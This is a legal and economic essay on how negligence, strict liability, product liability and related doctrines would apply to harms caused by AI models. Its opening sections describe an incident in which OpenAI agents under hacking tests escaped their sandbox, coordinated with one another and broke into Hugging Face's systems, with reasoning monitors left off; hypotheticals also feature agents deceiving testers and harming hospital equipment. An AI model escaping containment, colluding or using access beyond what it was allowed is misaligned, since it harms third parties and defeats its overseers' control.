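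Better evidence comes from Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI employee who was the company's first security hire. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Herbert-Voss recalled working there on what would happen when models could cheat their way "through the infrastructure" to reach their objectives. This closely describes the July incident. KQED also mentions a test in April in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model got out of an isolated system after a researcher asked it to try. That test made it foreseeable that a model could escape, but not that one would try without being asked.

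OpenAI had some warning of that from its own tests. An agent had already got onto the internet in May. The company's models had also never correctly answered 198 of the 898 hacking problems, and a model that cannot solve a problem may look for the answer elsewhere. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. It also acknowledged that cheating of this general kind has a long history, citing a game-playing system from a decade ago.

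There is also a reasonable case that OpenAI was not negligent. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Agents that were supposed to work separately found one another and divided up the work, which the company had not expected. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signs should have led to a quicker response, but negligence law does not allow a court to judge by hindsight. However, it would not help OpenAI much to argue that the staff who saw the signs in May were not the ones in charge in July, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs.

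OpenAI's public defence may also count against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint has some force as a point about fairness, but if every major lab had identified the challenge by July, a reasonable developer would have had it in mind. OpenAI could answer that the labs learned much of this from the incident itself.

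The evidence suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen both the danger of the activity and the kind of harm, but not the route the agents took. The test consisted of asking models to break into software, so it is hard to call a break-in an unforeseeable kind of harm. The incident therefore resembles the flood more than the seizures. If strict liability covered this sort of loss, a court would not need to examine the missed warnings.

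A negligence claim would depend on those warnings and on the precautions OpenAI left out. The company already had systems that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That finding may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring for this type of behaviour. Still, the failure to monitor the tests looks hard to justify. OpenAI had a reason to switch off safeguards, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack, but monitoring would not have affected that measurement.

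### A loss without physical harm

Hugging Face would probably lose a strict liability claim even if a court accepted all of this, because the rule for abnormally dangerous activities applies to physical harm. The company lost data and had to pay for the cleanup. It could argue that its servers were damaged property because it could not use them safely until it rebuilt them. But a court might call that loss purely financial, like the loss from a worm that only erases files.

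Negligence law has its own limit, usually called the economic loss rule. A careless defendant generally does not have to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In the English case Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), a contractor's workmen cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit it lost because it could not melt more until the power came back.

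California's Supreme Court applied a similar limit in the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019). Gas had leaked from a storage site near Los Angeles for almost four months, and thousands of households moved out. Local businesses lost many customers and sued the gas company for negligence. The court accepted that their losses were real but refused to allow claims for purely economic harm, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to recover.

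Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses. The agents entered its own systems, so a court could allow its claim without also allowing one from every company that lost money because Hugging Face was busy. A court might make an exception for that reason, or treat altered files as damaged property. But Hugging Face could not count on either outcome, and proving that the break-in was foreseeable would not remove the problem.

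Suppose instead that the agents had guessed the answers were on a hospital's network and had shut down a patient's ventilator while searching it. The evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen would be almost the same. But the harm would be physical, so the economic loss rule would not bar a negligence claim by the patient's family, and a strict liability claim would at least be arguable. Under current law, a developer's liability for an escaped agent may depend heavily on where the agent happens to go.

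Because the break-in hurt nobody, California's frontier AI law did not even require OpenAI to tell the state about it, as KQED notes.

### The claims so far

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. The two companies worked together on the investigation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security team special access to its models. The people who have sued over the incident were not its direct victims.

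The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have demanded an explanation from the company, a step short of a lawsuit. California sued on November 16. It seeks $2,500 for each proven violation of the state's unfair competition law by each defendant, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. The claim for penalties does not depend on how much Hugging Face lost. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators.

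Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission and from using unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

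LASST relies partly on California's computer crime statute, which suits this kind of loss better than either negligence or strict liability. It lets a computer's owner recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether an intruder had altered or damaged anything, which covers some of Hugging Face's costs. But the statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly and without permission". Knowledge is harder to prove than foreseeability, because a company may not know about a break-in that it should have anticipated. LASST alleges that people at OpenAI either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out. It argues that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. What one team observed in late May gives that argument some support, but it doesn't prove that the company knew in July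 about an attack on Hugging Face.

The group also cites a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore cannot escape liability just by saying that the agents, not the company, chose to attack Hugging Face. But the law rules out only that argument, so a developer facing a negligence claim can still say that it could not have foreseen what its agents would do.

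## Can negligence be stretched to cover failures nobody could predict?

Negligence can probably cover many failures that a developer did not predict, as long as the developer had reason to know that something serious might go wrong. Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan disagree about how much further it extends. If negligence can already cover most of these failures, strict liability adds much less.

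### Can releasing a model be careless in itself?

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) compares AI developers to drivers. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court deciding whether the driver was careful usually asks whether they were drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the danger to other people, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

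In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil applied this to unpredictable failures. He wrote that some harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, he argued, the plaintiff cannot point to any precaution the company should have taken, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

Ramakrishnan, who quotes these passages, thinks they are wrong about the law. The company could have decided not to release the model. If it knew that a serious danger remained and released the model anyway, a jury could find that the release itself was careless. Economists might describe releasing the model as a choice about activity level, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is at least as natural to call it a lack of care. Jurors would probably never hear of the distinction, because California's standard instruction just tells them to decide how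 a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

He cites two cases. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a Manchester cricket ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road. Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In Lance v Wyeth (2014), the estate of a woman who had taken a diet drug argued that the manufacturer should never have sold it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

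These cases support Ramakrishnan's point but also show its limits. Miss Stone lost because the House of Lords thought the risk too small to make the club negligent, even though the accident was foreseeable. Batsmen had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in some 30 years. In Lance, liability depended on what the company knew or should have known. It is also hard to show that a model millions of people find useful is "too harmful for anyone to use."

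Ramakrishnan's argument works best when a developer knows that dangers remain but cannot say what they are. Suppose a new agent often deceives its testers and nobody can explain why. The developer releases it anyway, with full access to customers' computers, and the agent wrecks a factory's machinery by a method nobody had imagined. The factory's owner can argue that no reasonable developer would have released an agent with that record, without having to prove that the method was predictable.

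The argument is weaker when the tests have gone well, because the only evidence against the company may then be that new models sometimes surprise their developers. The same could be said of any release, so a jury could hardly call this one negligent on that ground without calling them all negligent. The argument fails for a product like the noise-removal model that damaged its users' hearing, because every expert had thought it harmless.

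Negligence also leaves victims without compensation when a release was dangerous but reasonable. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that its new medical model will fail in some unknown way and do $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. Waiting a year would remove the danger but deprive patients of $50 million in benefits. Under the Learned Hand formula, releasing the model now is not negligent, so the victims get nothing if it fails. Judges and scholars have long explained strict liability as a backup for activities that are reasonable but extraordinarily dangerous, according to *Just Strict Liability*, a Cardozo Law Review article that criticises the idea.

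So Weil goes too far in saying that negligence cannot cover unpredictable behaviour, but the cases Ramakrishnan cites do not close the gap in liability that worries Weil. The two also disagree about how courts will behave. Ramakrishnan thinks society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving but would not excuse a company for releasing a dangerous AI system just because the harm was hard to predict. That seems right for a model that steals or kills. But he also thinks judges may need to dismiss early many claims about the misuse of models, to avoid discouraging useful models, and those plaintiffs would never reach a sympathetic jury.

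### What have developers argued so far?

Ramakrishnan looked for but found no case in which a developer answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks the first argument would backfire, because a company that admits releasing a dangerous model it could not make safer exposes itself to punitive damages.

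One of his examples is Raine v OpenAI. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. They allege that his death was the predictable result of OpenAI's design choices, not an "unforeseen edge case", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that the company's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release.

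OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the company's statement that Adam had shown signs of risk, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used the chatbot. OpenAI used the word "unforeseeable" only about the user, in a passage Futurism quotes that blames the death partly on Adam's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, along with other kinds of misuse.

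Ramakrishnan's finding is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI could hardly have claimed that nobody knew a chatbot might harm a suicidal user when it was relying on its tests for that danger. Later suits also concern familiar dangers. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers also represent the Raines, announced three more cases against OpenAI in October 2026, over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. A developer whose model did something new might well argue that nobody could have predicted the harm, an argument that others have avoided.

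### The behavioural malfunction rule

Even when a developer has been careless, proving it can be slow and expensive. The plaintiff may need the company's internal documents and an expert who can explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that many suitable experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and that independent testing organisations depend on the developers for access to their models.

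Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, and the jury could find for her but would not have to. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction. The model might do something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, such as stealing money. It might violate a clear expectation of safety, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. Or it might act against the developer's specific intentions.

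The proposal builds on a rule called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking past. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. One American version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the damage, which is hard to show when a customer was giving the model instructions. Ramakrishnan prefers the Third Restatement's version, which requires only that accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

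His rule would help the shopkeepers whose shops flooded after an AI agent sent a false maintenance notice to a water company. A person who deliberately sent such a notice would be committing a crime, so the shopkeepers could reach a jury without naming a precaution the developer had missed. But the developer could still point to its careful containment, and the jury might well find that it was not negligent.

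The rule would do less for the people who had seizures after an escaped agent wrote to them. They could say that the agent broke a clear expectation of safety, since nobody expects a conversation to cause a seizure. But the rule only helps them prove carelessness, and they would still have to show that seizures were a foreseeable kind of harm.

The comparison with the barrel is also open to question, because we know that careful people can keep barrels inside a warehouse but not how often a careful developer's model will misbehave. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that even the leading labs "don't really know how to build safe systems right now". If he is right, even a careful company's model may malfunction, so a malfunction is poor evidence of carelessness.

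Ramakrishnan replies that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because developers know to test for that. It is much less convincing for behaviour that no model has shown before. If juries found developers liable in those cases too, the rule would in practice be strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument would move negligence somewhat in that direction.

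### Financial and emotional harm

Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care. The economic loss rule would now usually defeat a claim by someone who lost her savings to a scam run by a model, and negligence law similarly limits claims for emotional distress.

He proposes a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that act in ways that would be crimes or deliberate torts if humans did the same. He relies partly on Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The bank allegedly knew, or should have known, that this employee was at special risk of committing fraud.

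One of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in. A model keeps getting into a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends a lot of money investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. He suggests that a court, guided by the federal computer crime statute, could recognise a duty to take care not to release such a model. If courts extended that duty to models under test, Hugging Face would have a way round the economic loss rule. In this respect, negligence would reach further than strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers only physical harm. But the developer would still be liable only for failing to guard against misconduct it could have foreseen.

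### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. In Garcia v Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot. A federal trial judge in Florida held that the chatbot was a product and let the case continue. The companies agreed to settle Garcia and four related cases in January 2026, so the ruling is still only one trial court's. Courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. The Raines' lawyers allowed for this uncertainty by including claims for both strict product liability and negligence in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*.

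Much of product liability depends on fault, though lawyers often call it strict. A flaw in a model usually affects every copy, so the plaintiff has to show that the design is defective. Many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and asking whether a safer alternative was feasible, which is close to the Learned Hand comparison. California makes the company prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, but the jury still has to consider how likely the harm was. If no safer design existed, courts rarely call a useful product defective just because it is dangerous.

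A failure-to-warn claim depends more directly on foreseeability. In Anderson v Owens-Corning Fiberglas (1991), California's Supreme Court allowed an asbestos manufacturer to defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the danger when it sold the product.

Under the consumer expectations test, a stricter test for design defects, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. In the test's purest form, what the manufacturer could have known is irrelevant. The users of the noise-removal model could argue that nobody expects an ordinary phone call to damage their hearing. They might win in a state that uses this test and treats software as a product, although they would lose under both Rylands v Fletcher and the Third Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities. But not every state uses the test, and some limit it to cases that jurors can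 judge from everyday experience.

Product liability also applies only when a company has sold or commercially distributed something. Ramakrishnan explains that it does not cover a model that escapes during internal testing or weights stolen from the developer. It may not cover weights that a developer publishes without a commercial motive. The consumer expectations test also works badly for bystanders, who may have no expectations about the product. Product liability is therefore of little use for many of the frontier AI accidents that worry people most.

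### Vicarious liability

An employer must pay for the torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some scholars would make AI developers or users liable for their models in the same way. If an AI agent defrauded someone while doing its job, the developer would have to pay, even if the developer could not have foreseen the fraud. Ramakrishnan accepts that this makes sense for conduct that would be an intentional tort if a human did it.

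With accidents, however, a court would still have to consider fault and foreseeability to decide whether the model itself had been negligent. It might compare the model's error rate with that of human professionals, but Ramakrishnan sees problems with this. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate will be much the same as the model's. And it is hard to find a human equivalent for a general-purpose assistant that runs an entire house.

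The results could also be arbitrary. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made the answer up, it looks negligent. If it found the answer in a database that the developer had carelessly supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, although the harm is the same. Vicarious liability also has limits. An employer is not usually liable for something an employee does entirely outside the job, and a model that strangers have downloaded no longer acts on its developer's behalf.

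Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that uses a similar idea. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. To recover from the developer under the bill, the victims would have to prove that this conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Whether the developer could have foreseen it would not matter.

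### Proving what caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. Weil thinks this will be difficult with AI. Suppose a company skips some safety tests and its model later gives a user dangerous advice. The user has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem, and that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back. Nobody can settle this by tracing the advice through the model's billions of internal numbers. Proof is even harder if nobody had imagined the failure, because testers mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of.

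Under strict liability, the user would not have to connect her injury to the missing tests. She would only have to show that the company's abnormally dangerous activity caused the injury, and that the injury was the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise defeat deserving claims. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that she would have followed a warning. Many courts therefore apply a "heeding presumption" and assume that she would have, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

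In Zuchowicz v United States (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. It was hard to prove that the extra dose, and not the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a court may conclude that the negligence caused it. The earlier case of Gardner v National Bulk Carriers (1962) went further. A ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a rescue attempt would have saved the sailor.

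These decisions would help a plaintiff whose injury came from a danger the developer should have tested for. If a company never checks whether its chatbot encourages suicide, it makes such a death more likely, and Calabresi's reasoning applies naturally. It is harder to say that skipping a test made an accident more likely when the test was not designed to find the failure that caused it. In that case, the plaintiff would do better to argue, as Ramakrishnan does, that the release itself was careless. She could then say that the model would not have hurt her if the company had not released it.

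Under either negligence or strict liability, a plaintiff must show that the model played a part in her injury. OpenAI disputes this in Raine, and it could do the same under strict liability. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to find out which model the attacker used, especially if he ran a downloaded copy on his own computers. Ramakrishnan suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that strict liability might make judges more demanding about causation. Judges are now often lenient about it when the evidence of carelessness is strong, but plaintiffs would have less reason to collect that evidence under strict liability.

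## Would strict liability make developers search for unknown hazards?

Strict liability would give a developer that can pay for the harm a good reason to search for hazards it already half suspects. It would give much less reason to search for hazards the developer doesn't suspect at all, and it could make some companies more reluctant to keep records that victims might use in court. Most of the evidence comes from economic models, which show what each rule rewards but not how companies behave.

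### Care and activity levels

The standard economic comparison of the two rules is Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He assumes people care only about average gains and losses, lawsuits cost nothing, and courts can always tell whether somebody took due care. Under those conditions, both rules lead drivers to drive carefully, but only strict liability makes them, like Posner's balloonist, count the likely harm to others when they decide how much to drive.

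For a business, the difference affects prices. Careful taxi drivers do not pay for accidents under negligence, so their fares are too low and people take too many taxis. The same is true of the AI-driven trucks in the earlier example, where the expected loss from accidents was $5 a trip with a safety driver on board. If a trip earns the company $3, the company will make it under negligence, although the trip does more harm than good, but would cancel it under strict liability.

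Shavell also considers customers who misjudge a danger, such as diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning. Under negligence they eat out too often, because the price of a meal leaves out the cost of illnesses that restaurants cause despite taking care. Under strict liability the price includes that cost, so diners don't need to know the risk. This is attractive for AI, whose users can seldom judge how dangerous a model is, but it works only for harm that money can make good. Shavell points out that a diner who dies gets nothing from the compensation.

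Victims can also affect how many accidents happen. If drivers pay for every accident, careful pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right activity level, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better choice when reducing injurers' activity matters more than reducing victims' activity. That is probably the case when an escaped agent hurts strangers, who can hardly cut back on the activity that exposed them to it. It is less clear when a hospital chooses to connect an agent to its equipment.

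### When is a search worth its cost?

In the 1980 model, injurers already know how dangerous their activity is. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) lets them pay to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report Shavell's finding that strict liability leads injurers to gather information whenever it is worth the cost. Under negligence, the result depends on how courts treat injurers who did not know the risk.

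Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, which will cause $1 billion of harm if nobody fixes it. A search costs $20 million and has a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Fixing it then costs $10 million. The expected cost to everyone, developer and victims together, is:

- without the search: 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million
- with the search: $20 million + (0.1 × 0.6 × $10 million) + (0.1 × 0.4 × $1 billion) = $60.6 million

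The search therefore saves $39.4 million on average. Whether the developer searches depends on how much of the cost it bears.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without search | Developer's expected cost with search | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $60.6 million | Yes |
| Negligence that excuses unknown hazards | $0 | $20.6 million | No |
| Negligence with a duty to search | $100 million | $20.6 million | Yes |

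Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe an "actual information" rule, under which the court asks only whether the injurer took enough care given what it knew. This rule excuses unknown hazards, so the developer is better off not looking for them. Even if the search itself were free, searching would cost the developer $600,000 on average, because it might find the flaw and then have to fix it.

Under the rule that Shavell called "complete" negligence, an injurer that fails to inform itself is liable however careful it was in other ways. The developer therefore searches to protect itself from liability. If the search misses the flaw, the victims bear the loss, which averages $40 million, whereas under strict liability the developer pays for that loss too.

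Strict liability and a duty to search thus lead to the same decision here. But a duty to search requires the court to estimate what the search was worth, which is very hard for an unknown hazard. Under strict liability, the developer makes that estimate itself and loses money if the estimate is wrong.

A court that guesses badly can also demand too much searching. If the search cost $70 million, the total expected cost would be $110.6 million with the search and $100 million without it, so the search would waste money. A developer that could escape all liability by searching would still do it, because its own expected cost would be $70.6 million rather than $100 million. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Louis Kaplow and Shavell also found in a 1992 model that negligence can reward too much investigation. Strict liability avoids this because a developer that searched would bear the full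 $110.6 million, so it would choose not to search.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in what a victim must prove about causation. Suppose the original $20 million search would find the flaw only 40 per cent of the time. It is still worth doing, since it cuts the total expected cost to $80.4 million, and a developer under strict liability would do it. But a victim suing in negligence normally has to show that the missing search would more likely than not have prevented her injury, and a 40 per cent chance is not enough. Unless the court relaxes that requirement, as Judge Calabresi did in Zuchowicz, the developer can skip the search and pay nothing.

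### What does the developer have to suspect?

Strict liability prompts a developer to search only if it thinks a flaw is likely enough. With the original figures, the search is worth its cost when the chance of a flaw is above about 3.4 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 2 per cent expects to lose $20 million without the search and about $28 million with it, so it does not search. Even if the true chance is 10 per cent, strict liability makes the developer pay only after an accident, when a search can no longer prevent it.

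Franzoni argues in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* that precautions depend on the injurer's beliefs about the danger under strict liability and on the victim's beliefs under negligence. He finds that negligence is better when the injurer is more worried than the victim. When the victim is more worried, he favours strict liability with damages above the victim's actual loss. This second case would include an AI company that is more confident in its model's safety than the people exposed to it are. The extra damages would offset the company's optimism, but they would also punish a company whose confidence was justified.

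A developer that cannot imagine any particular flaw may still expect one. If several of its earlier models did damage in ways that nobody had listed, it has reason to think the next one might too, and strict liability gives it a reason to act on that. Sometimes the best response will be to hold the model back. Suppose a search has almost no chance of finding the flaw, and the release would earn $80 million. A developer facing $100 million of expected liability would not release the model, while one that negligence law excuses would. (Whether holding it back is good for society also depends on the benefits to other people, which the $80 million leaves out.)

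The models also assume that strict liability covers whatever harm the flaw causes. Shavell's 1980 paper expressly sets aside limits on the scope of liability. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 2000), a survey of later work, explains that injurers take too little care if the law leaves out harm that their care could have prevented. The foreseeability limits in Cambridge Water and the Third Restatement can leave out such harm.

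If the hidden flaw would cause seizures of a kind no scientist had thought possible, the developer would not have to pay for them under Cambridge Water. Its expected cost would be zero without the search and $20.6 million with it, the same as under negligence that excuses unknown hazards, so it would not search. A court could avoid this result by asking what the developer would have foreseen after reasonable research, but that would amount to a duty to search, with the difficulty of deciding how much research is reasonable. A strict rule that keeps the foreseeability requirement therefore gives developers almost no incentive to look for new kinds of harm.

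### Insurance

Companies usually insure against large liabilities, and insurance can give them a financial reason not to investigate their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model an injurer that does not know whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot. If it learns the damage would be large, its premium rises, whereas if it stays ignorant it pays an average premium. A cautious company may prefer a certain premium of $50 million to an even chance of $10 million or $90 million. But knowing the likely damage also helps it choose the right precautions, so whether it investigates depends on which effect is stronger.

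This can happen under either rule, but in their model the incentive to find out is weaker under strict liability than under complete negligence. An injurer that finds out and takes due care is not liable under complete negligence, but still has to pay for accidents, or insure against them, under strict liability. An insurer can solve the problem by charging everybody the same premium and giving a rebate to those who investigate, discover that they are dangerous and pay for the extra precautions. However, Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that the insurer knows the chance of each outcome and can check whether its customer has investigated. Both would be difficult with a hazard that no insurer has seen before.

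There is little direct evidence on how people respond. Pannequin and Ropaul (2015), in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, designed a laboratory experiment in which a participant plays somebody whose business might cause an accident. She can spend money to make the harm smaller, buy liability insurance, or both. The experimenters compare how strict liability and negligence affect precautions and the demand for insurance. They also vary whether the probability of an accident is known. The experiment tests less directly whether people look for dangers, since the participant mainly chooses how to deal with an accident she already knows is possible.

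### When nobody knows the odds

Economists speak of ambiguity when people know what might happen but not how likely it is. In a 2007 model, Joshua Teitelbaum assumed that people facing ambiguity only partly trust their own estimates and give the rest of the weight to the best and worst outcomes. As ambiguity grows, optimists take less care and pessimists take more. Neither strict liability nor negligence reliably produces the right amount of care. The usual result is that the two rules lead to equally good care, but Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019) later wrote in *Tort Liability and Unawareness* that this equivalence breaks down in favour of negligence.

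The search example can show why. Suppose an optimistic developer gives 30 per cent weight to the original estimates and 70 per cent to the outcome in which the model has no flaw. Under strict liability, it expects not searching to cost $30 million (0.3 × $100 million) and searching to cost about $32.2 million (0.3 × $60.6 million + 0.7 × $20 million), so it does not search. Under negligence with a duty to search, it still expects not searching to cost $30 million, but it expects searching to cost only about $20.2 million because searching removes all the liability, so it searches.

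This is a real advantage of negligence, but only if the court knows which search to require. If the developer does not know the odds, the court may not either.

Chakravarty and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, also find that negligence is likely to work better than strict liability under ambiguity. They would combine it with punitive damages to influence behaviour that courts cannot observe. *The Negligence Rule Specificity under Radical Uncertainty* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the injurer and victim disagree about both the probability and the possible size of the damage, and only strict liability leads the injurer to take the best level of care, provided the injurer has enough money to pay for the damage. The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about how people respond to uncertainty, and nobody has established which assumption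 fits an AI company.

In *Liability law under scientific uncertainty*, Franzoni (2017) focuses more on who should bear the uncertainty. He treats doubt about the probability of harm as a burden in itself, which some people bear more easily than others. Strict liability is better when the injurer minds uncertainty less than the victim and can estimate the danger more precisely. Both may well be true of a large AI company and a person hurt by its model. But negligence is better when the harm is spread over very many people, because a million people can each absorb a loss of $1,000 more easily than one company can absorb $1 billion.

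An earlier version, *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015), adds that negligence does best when the same fault injures many people at once. A flaw in an AI model often does this, since every copy shares it. The argument for negligence is much weaker if the flaw kills a few people than if it costs millions of people a little money each. Franzoni also assumes that people's estimates are right on average, and says his analysis does not cover risks that science could not have discovered.

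### Hazards nobody has imagined

People cannot give even a vague probability for a hazard they have never imagined. Chakravarty and colleagues call this unawareness. Their example is that nobody in the 1980s realised that supporting anti-Soviet fighters in Afghanistan could lead to the destruction of the World Trade Center. In tort law, people may be unaware of a new technology, a new disease, or a link between a familiar product and a familiar injury.

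The model assumes that when people discover a new possibility, they reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. Suppose a developer thinks a test has a 90 per cent chance of going smoothly and a 10 per cent chance of crashing some computers, then learns that it also has a 5 per cent chance of causing seizures. The first two figures fall to 85.5 and 9.5 per cent, so a smooth test is still nine times as likely as a crash.

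Under either rule, the first lawsuit makes the hazard public. Under negligence, the court also announces how much care companies should take from then on, and other companies can infer something from that about how likely the harm is. Under strict liability, each company would have to work that out for itself. Chakravarty and colleagues kept this argument in their 2024 published version.

It is a good argument for a negligence rule after the first accident, but such a rule does not help the first victim or give anyone a reason to look for the hazard before then. The model also assumes that a court sets a precise standard of care, though the authors acknowledge that real courts may be less specific. Other companies would learn little from a ruling that a developer "should have monitored its agents more closely". The ruling might also come years after the accident, when they are all working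 on different AI models.

### Judging with hindsight

A court could keep the language of negligence or defective design but judge the company by what people learned later. Ben-Shahar, in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, a 1998 article on how this practice affects manufacturers' incentives, notes that courts often do so in product cases, although the law is unsettled. They consider information that emerged while people were using the product, even if it was not scientifically available when the company made it. Asbestos litigation is his main example. (California's Supreme Court took the other side in Anderson.)

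In the search example, judging the design with hindsight would work much like strict liability. After the accident, everybody knows that the flaw existed and that a $10 million fix would have prevented $1 billion of harm. A developer that did not make the fix is therefore liable, whether or not it searched. Its expected costs are again $100 million without the search and $60.6 million with it, so it searches. If the flaw had no affordable fix, a court using hindsight might decide that the design was reasonable, while strict liability would still make the developer pay.

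Hindsight also helps with new kinds of harm if the court uses it to decide what was foreseeable as well as which precautions were reasonable. But the court would then have to abandon the rule in The Wagon Mound, not just apply it more generously.

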